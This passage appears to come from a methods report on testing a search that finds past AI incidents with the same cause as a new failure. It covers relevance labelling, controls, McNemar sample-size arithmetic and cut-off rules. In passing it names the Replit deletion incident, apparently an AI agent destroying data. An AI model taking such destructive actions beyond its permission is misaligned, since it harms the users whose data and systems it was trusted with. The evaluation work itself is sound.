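| Another article on the Coco crash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serve robot that hit a shelter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery robot that tipped over on a kerb | No | Yes | No |
| Cleaning robot that drove into a glass door | No | No | Can't tell |

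Only the Serve crash counts as a right answer, because it's a different event with the same cause. Once right answers are marked this way, the organisation can score each search with the usual ranking measures. The Korean maritime study had no answers marked this way, so its scores are weak evidence of whether its search finds incidents with the same cause.

Experts need a shared rule for how alike two causes must be. They could ask whether the repair for one failure would also have prevented the other. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students agreed more after they got a chart that broke each decision into guided questions. With a chart for AI incidents, experts could first check whether the record states a cause, then identify which part of the system failed, and finally judge whether the same repair would have prevented both failures.

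Non-experts cost less to hire than experts, but they may judge too many past incidents relevant, which would make a poor precedent search look good. *Mix and Match* (2018) compared crowd workers with professional assessors. In one collection, the crowd agreed with the professionals on 76% of the relevant documents but only 63% of the irrelevant ones.

Legal practitioners took about three minutes for each relevance judgement in *Diverse legal case search* (2023). At that speed, three experts who each judged 20 candidates for each of 100 failures would need 300 hours in total. A language model could make some of the judgements. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval* (2024), Ma, Chu and colleagues had a model extract the facts of each case before comparing them, and report high consistency with experts. People should still judge a random sample,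 particularly if the search uses a similar model, because the two models could make the same mistakes.

Dates need care too. Ngo and colleagues excluded cases later than the query, since a judge can't cite a future decision. When Cho and colleagues tried this, their score fell. Their program had extracted years from the text, and by those years 12.7% of the right answers in their pool seemed to be later than the query.

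If a test on the Replit deletion included later incidents, such as the PocketOS case, it would exaggerate what an analyst could have found at the time. An incident record should therefore store when the event became public and when its cause did. Ghosh and colleagues avoid including later incidents by searching a copy of their incident collection frozen before the new failure.

### Four conditions for testing diagnosis

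To find out whether precedents improve diagnosis, the organisation can give analysts or a language model the same failures under four conditions:

| Condition | Explanation ruled out if the search's results do better |
|---|---|
| No cases | The diagnoses would have been just as good without any cases |
| Unrelated cases | Any past cases would help, for instance by showing what a good diagnosis looks like |
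| Same goal, different cause | General knowledge about this kind of system is enough |
| The search's own results | (the condition being tested) |

Unrelated cases are an important control because random failure summaries produced part of the improvement in the CORRECT experiments. Cases with the same goal but a different cause are a harder control. *Indian Legal NLP Benchmarks*, a 2021 survey, notes a similar difference in law, where telling a land case from a murder case is much easier than deciding which of two murder cases is closer to a third. The retrieval test supplies these harder controls because experts have already marked the cases that share a goal but not a cause.

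Every condition that includes past cases should have the same number of cases, of about the same length, each with a stated cause. Suppose a model gets 46 of 100 diagnoses right with no cases, 50 with unrelated cases, 53 with same-goal cases and 54 with the search's results. Most of the gain would not come from matching causes, and a simple search by goal would be almost as useful. If same-goal cases instead lowered the score below 46, that would suggest that plausible but wrong precedents mislead the model.

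Ghosh and colleagues' test of Diviner, a diagnosis system at Meta, shows why these controls are necessary. Adding Diviner to a Claude model raised the model's score for identifying the exact cause by 11 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 20. Diviner retrieves past incidents but also adds expert workflows, teams of agents and rules for handling evidence, and they acknowledge that the test can't show how much any one part contributed.

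The scoring method used to evaluate Diviner is worth copying. It separately measures whether a diagnosis names the exact cause, points in a useful direction, and is supported by the evidence. In everyday use, Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. An automated judge assigns the scores, and two experts checked a sample without knowing the judge's scores or which version of the system had produced each diagnosis.

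A language model can diagnose the same failure under all four conditions, in a separate session for each. A person would remember the failure, so four analysts should each diagnose it under a different condition, then switch conditions for the next failure. Tests with a language model should use private or very recent failures, because a model that learned the cause of a public failure in training may get it right under every condition, leaving no room for precedents to help.

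### How many failures the test needs

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 failures with established causes, first without cases and then, in a new session, with the search's results. These are invented results:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without cases** | 36 | 10 |
| **Wrong without cases** | 18 | 36 |

The search corrects 18 diagnoses and spoils 10, so the number of right diagnoses rises from 46 to 54. An exact McNemar test checks whether this could be chance. It ignores the 72 failures where the result stayed the same. If the search made no difference, each of the other 28 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 is:

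p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,10)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.185

Here C(28,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 28 diagnoses the search made worse. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 18% of the time, so the gain may not be real. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 percentage points worse to 18 points better.

With 200 failures and the same proportions, p would fall just below 0.05. But a test of that size would miss a real gain of 8 points nearly half the time, because luck would often make the observed gain smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the organisation would need roughly this many failures:

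n = (1.96√c + 0.84√(c − g²))² / g²

If the share of diagnoses that change, *c*, is 0.28 and the gain, *g*, is 0.08, the number of failures needed, *n*, is about 340. The exact test needs slightly more. If unrelated cases already provide half the gain, showing that the search beats them requires detecting a 4-point difference. That would take about 1,400 failures if the same share of diagnoses changed.

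Few organisations have that many failures with established causes. They can reduce the number they need by running the model several times on each failure and using its most common answer, which removes some of the random changes in its answers. If this lowered *c* to 0.16 without changing the gain, about 190 failures would be enough to detect an 8-point gain. Ten failures from the same faulty update aren't independent tests, so the organisation should include only one of them or analyse them as a group.

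Whoever runs the test should also read the 10 spoiled diagnoses, whatever the p-value is. If the model copied the top precedent's cause in most of them, better instructions might prevent the harm without any change to the search.

### Signs of failure in daily use

A search that passed its test can still deteriorate as the collection and the failures change. Some problems are easy to spot:

- The same few incidents come back for every query. The AIID's similarity panel had a related problem with coding agents.
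- Replacing the company's name or rewording the description produces a completely different list.
- Most results are further reports on the same event.
- No recent incidents appear, perhaps because the index has stopped updating.
- Analysts often adopt the first result's cause, and investigators later reject it.
- Results arrive after the analyst has already found the cause. Ghosh and colleagues note that an experienced engineer can be faster than an AI agent when a failure is familiar.

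A precedent search can give wrong results high confidence scores. In one test, Cho and colleagues' program wrongly returned 762 cases and gave 598 of them scores over 90%. Many looked like precedents because they used similar words.

### When to return nothing

The search should return no precedent if no incident scores above a minimum, or if the only matches are reports on the same event. If the description gives no clue to the cause, a search by cause should return nothing, although a search by goal may still be useful. Incidents with the same goal and no known cause belong in a separate list, so that nobody mistakes them for explanations.

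The minimum score should be chosen using one set of failures, and the search tested on another. Cho and colleagues found that a single minimum score chosen this way did almost as well as the best possible one, and better than six more complicated rules. Ngo and colleagues instead predicted how many cases to return for each query. They credit this with some of their success but don't report results without it. A single minimum score is the simpler place to start.

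The organisation can test the cut-off by temporarily removing every known precedent for a failure and searching again. Anything the search still returns is either a false match or a precedent that the experts missed. The search tool must also distinguish an empty result from a technical fault, so that an analyst doesn't record "no precedent found" when the search never finished. Diviner, for example, doesn't treat a query that timed out as evidence that something is absent.
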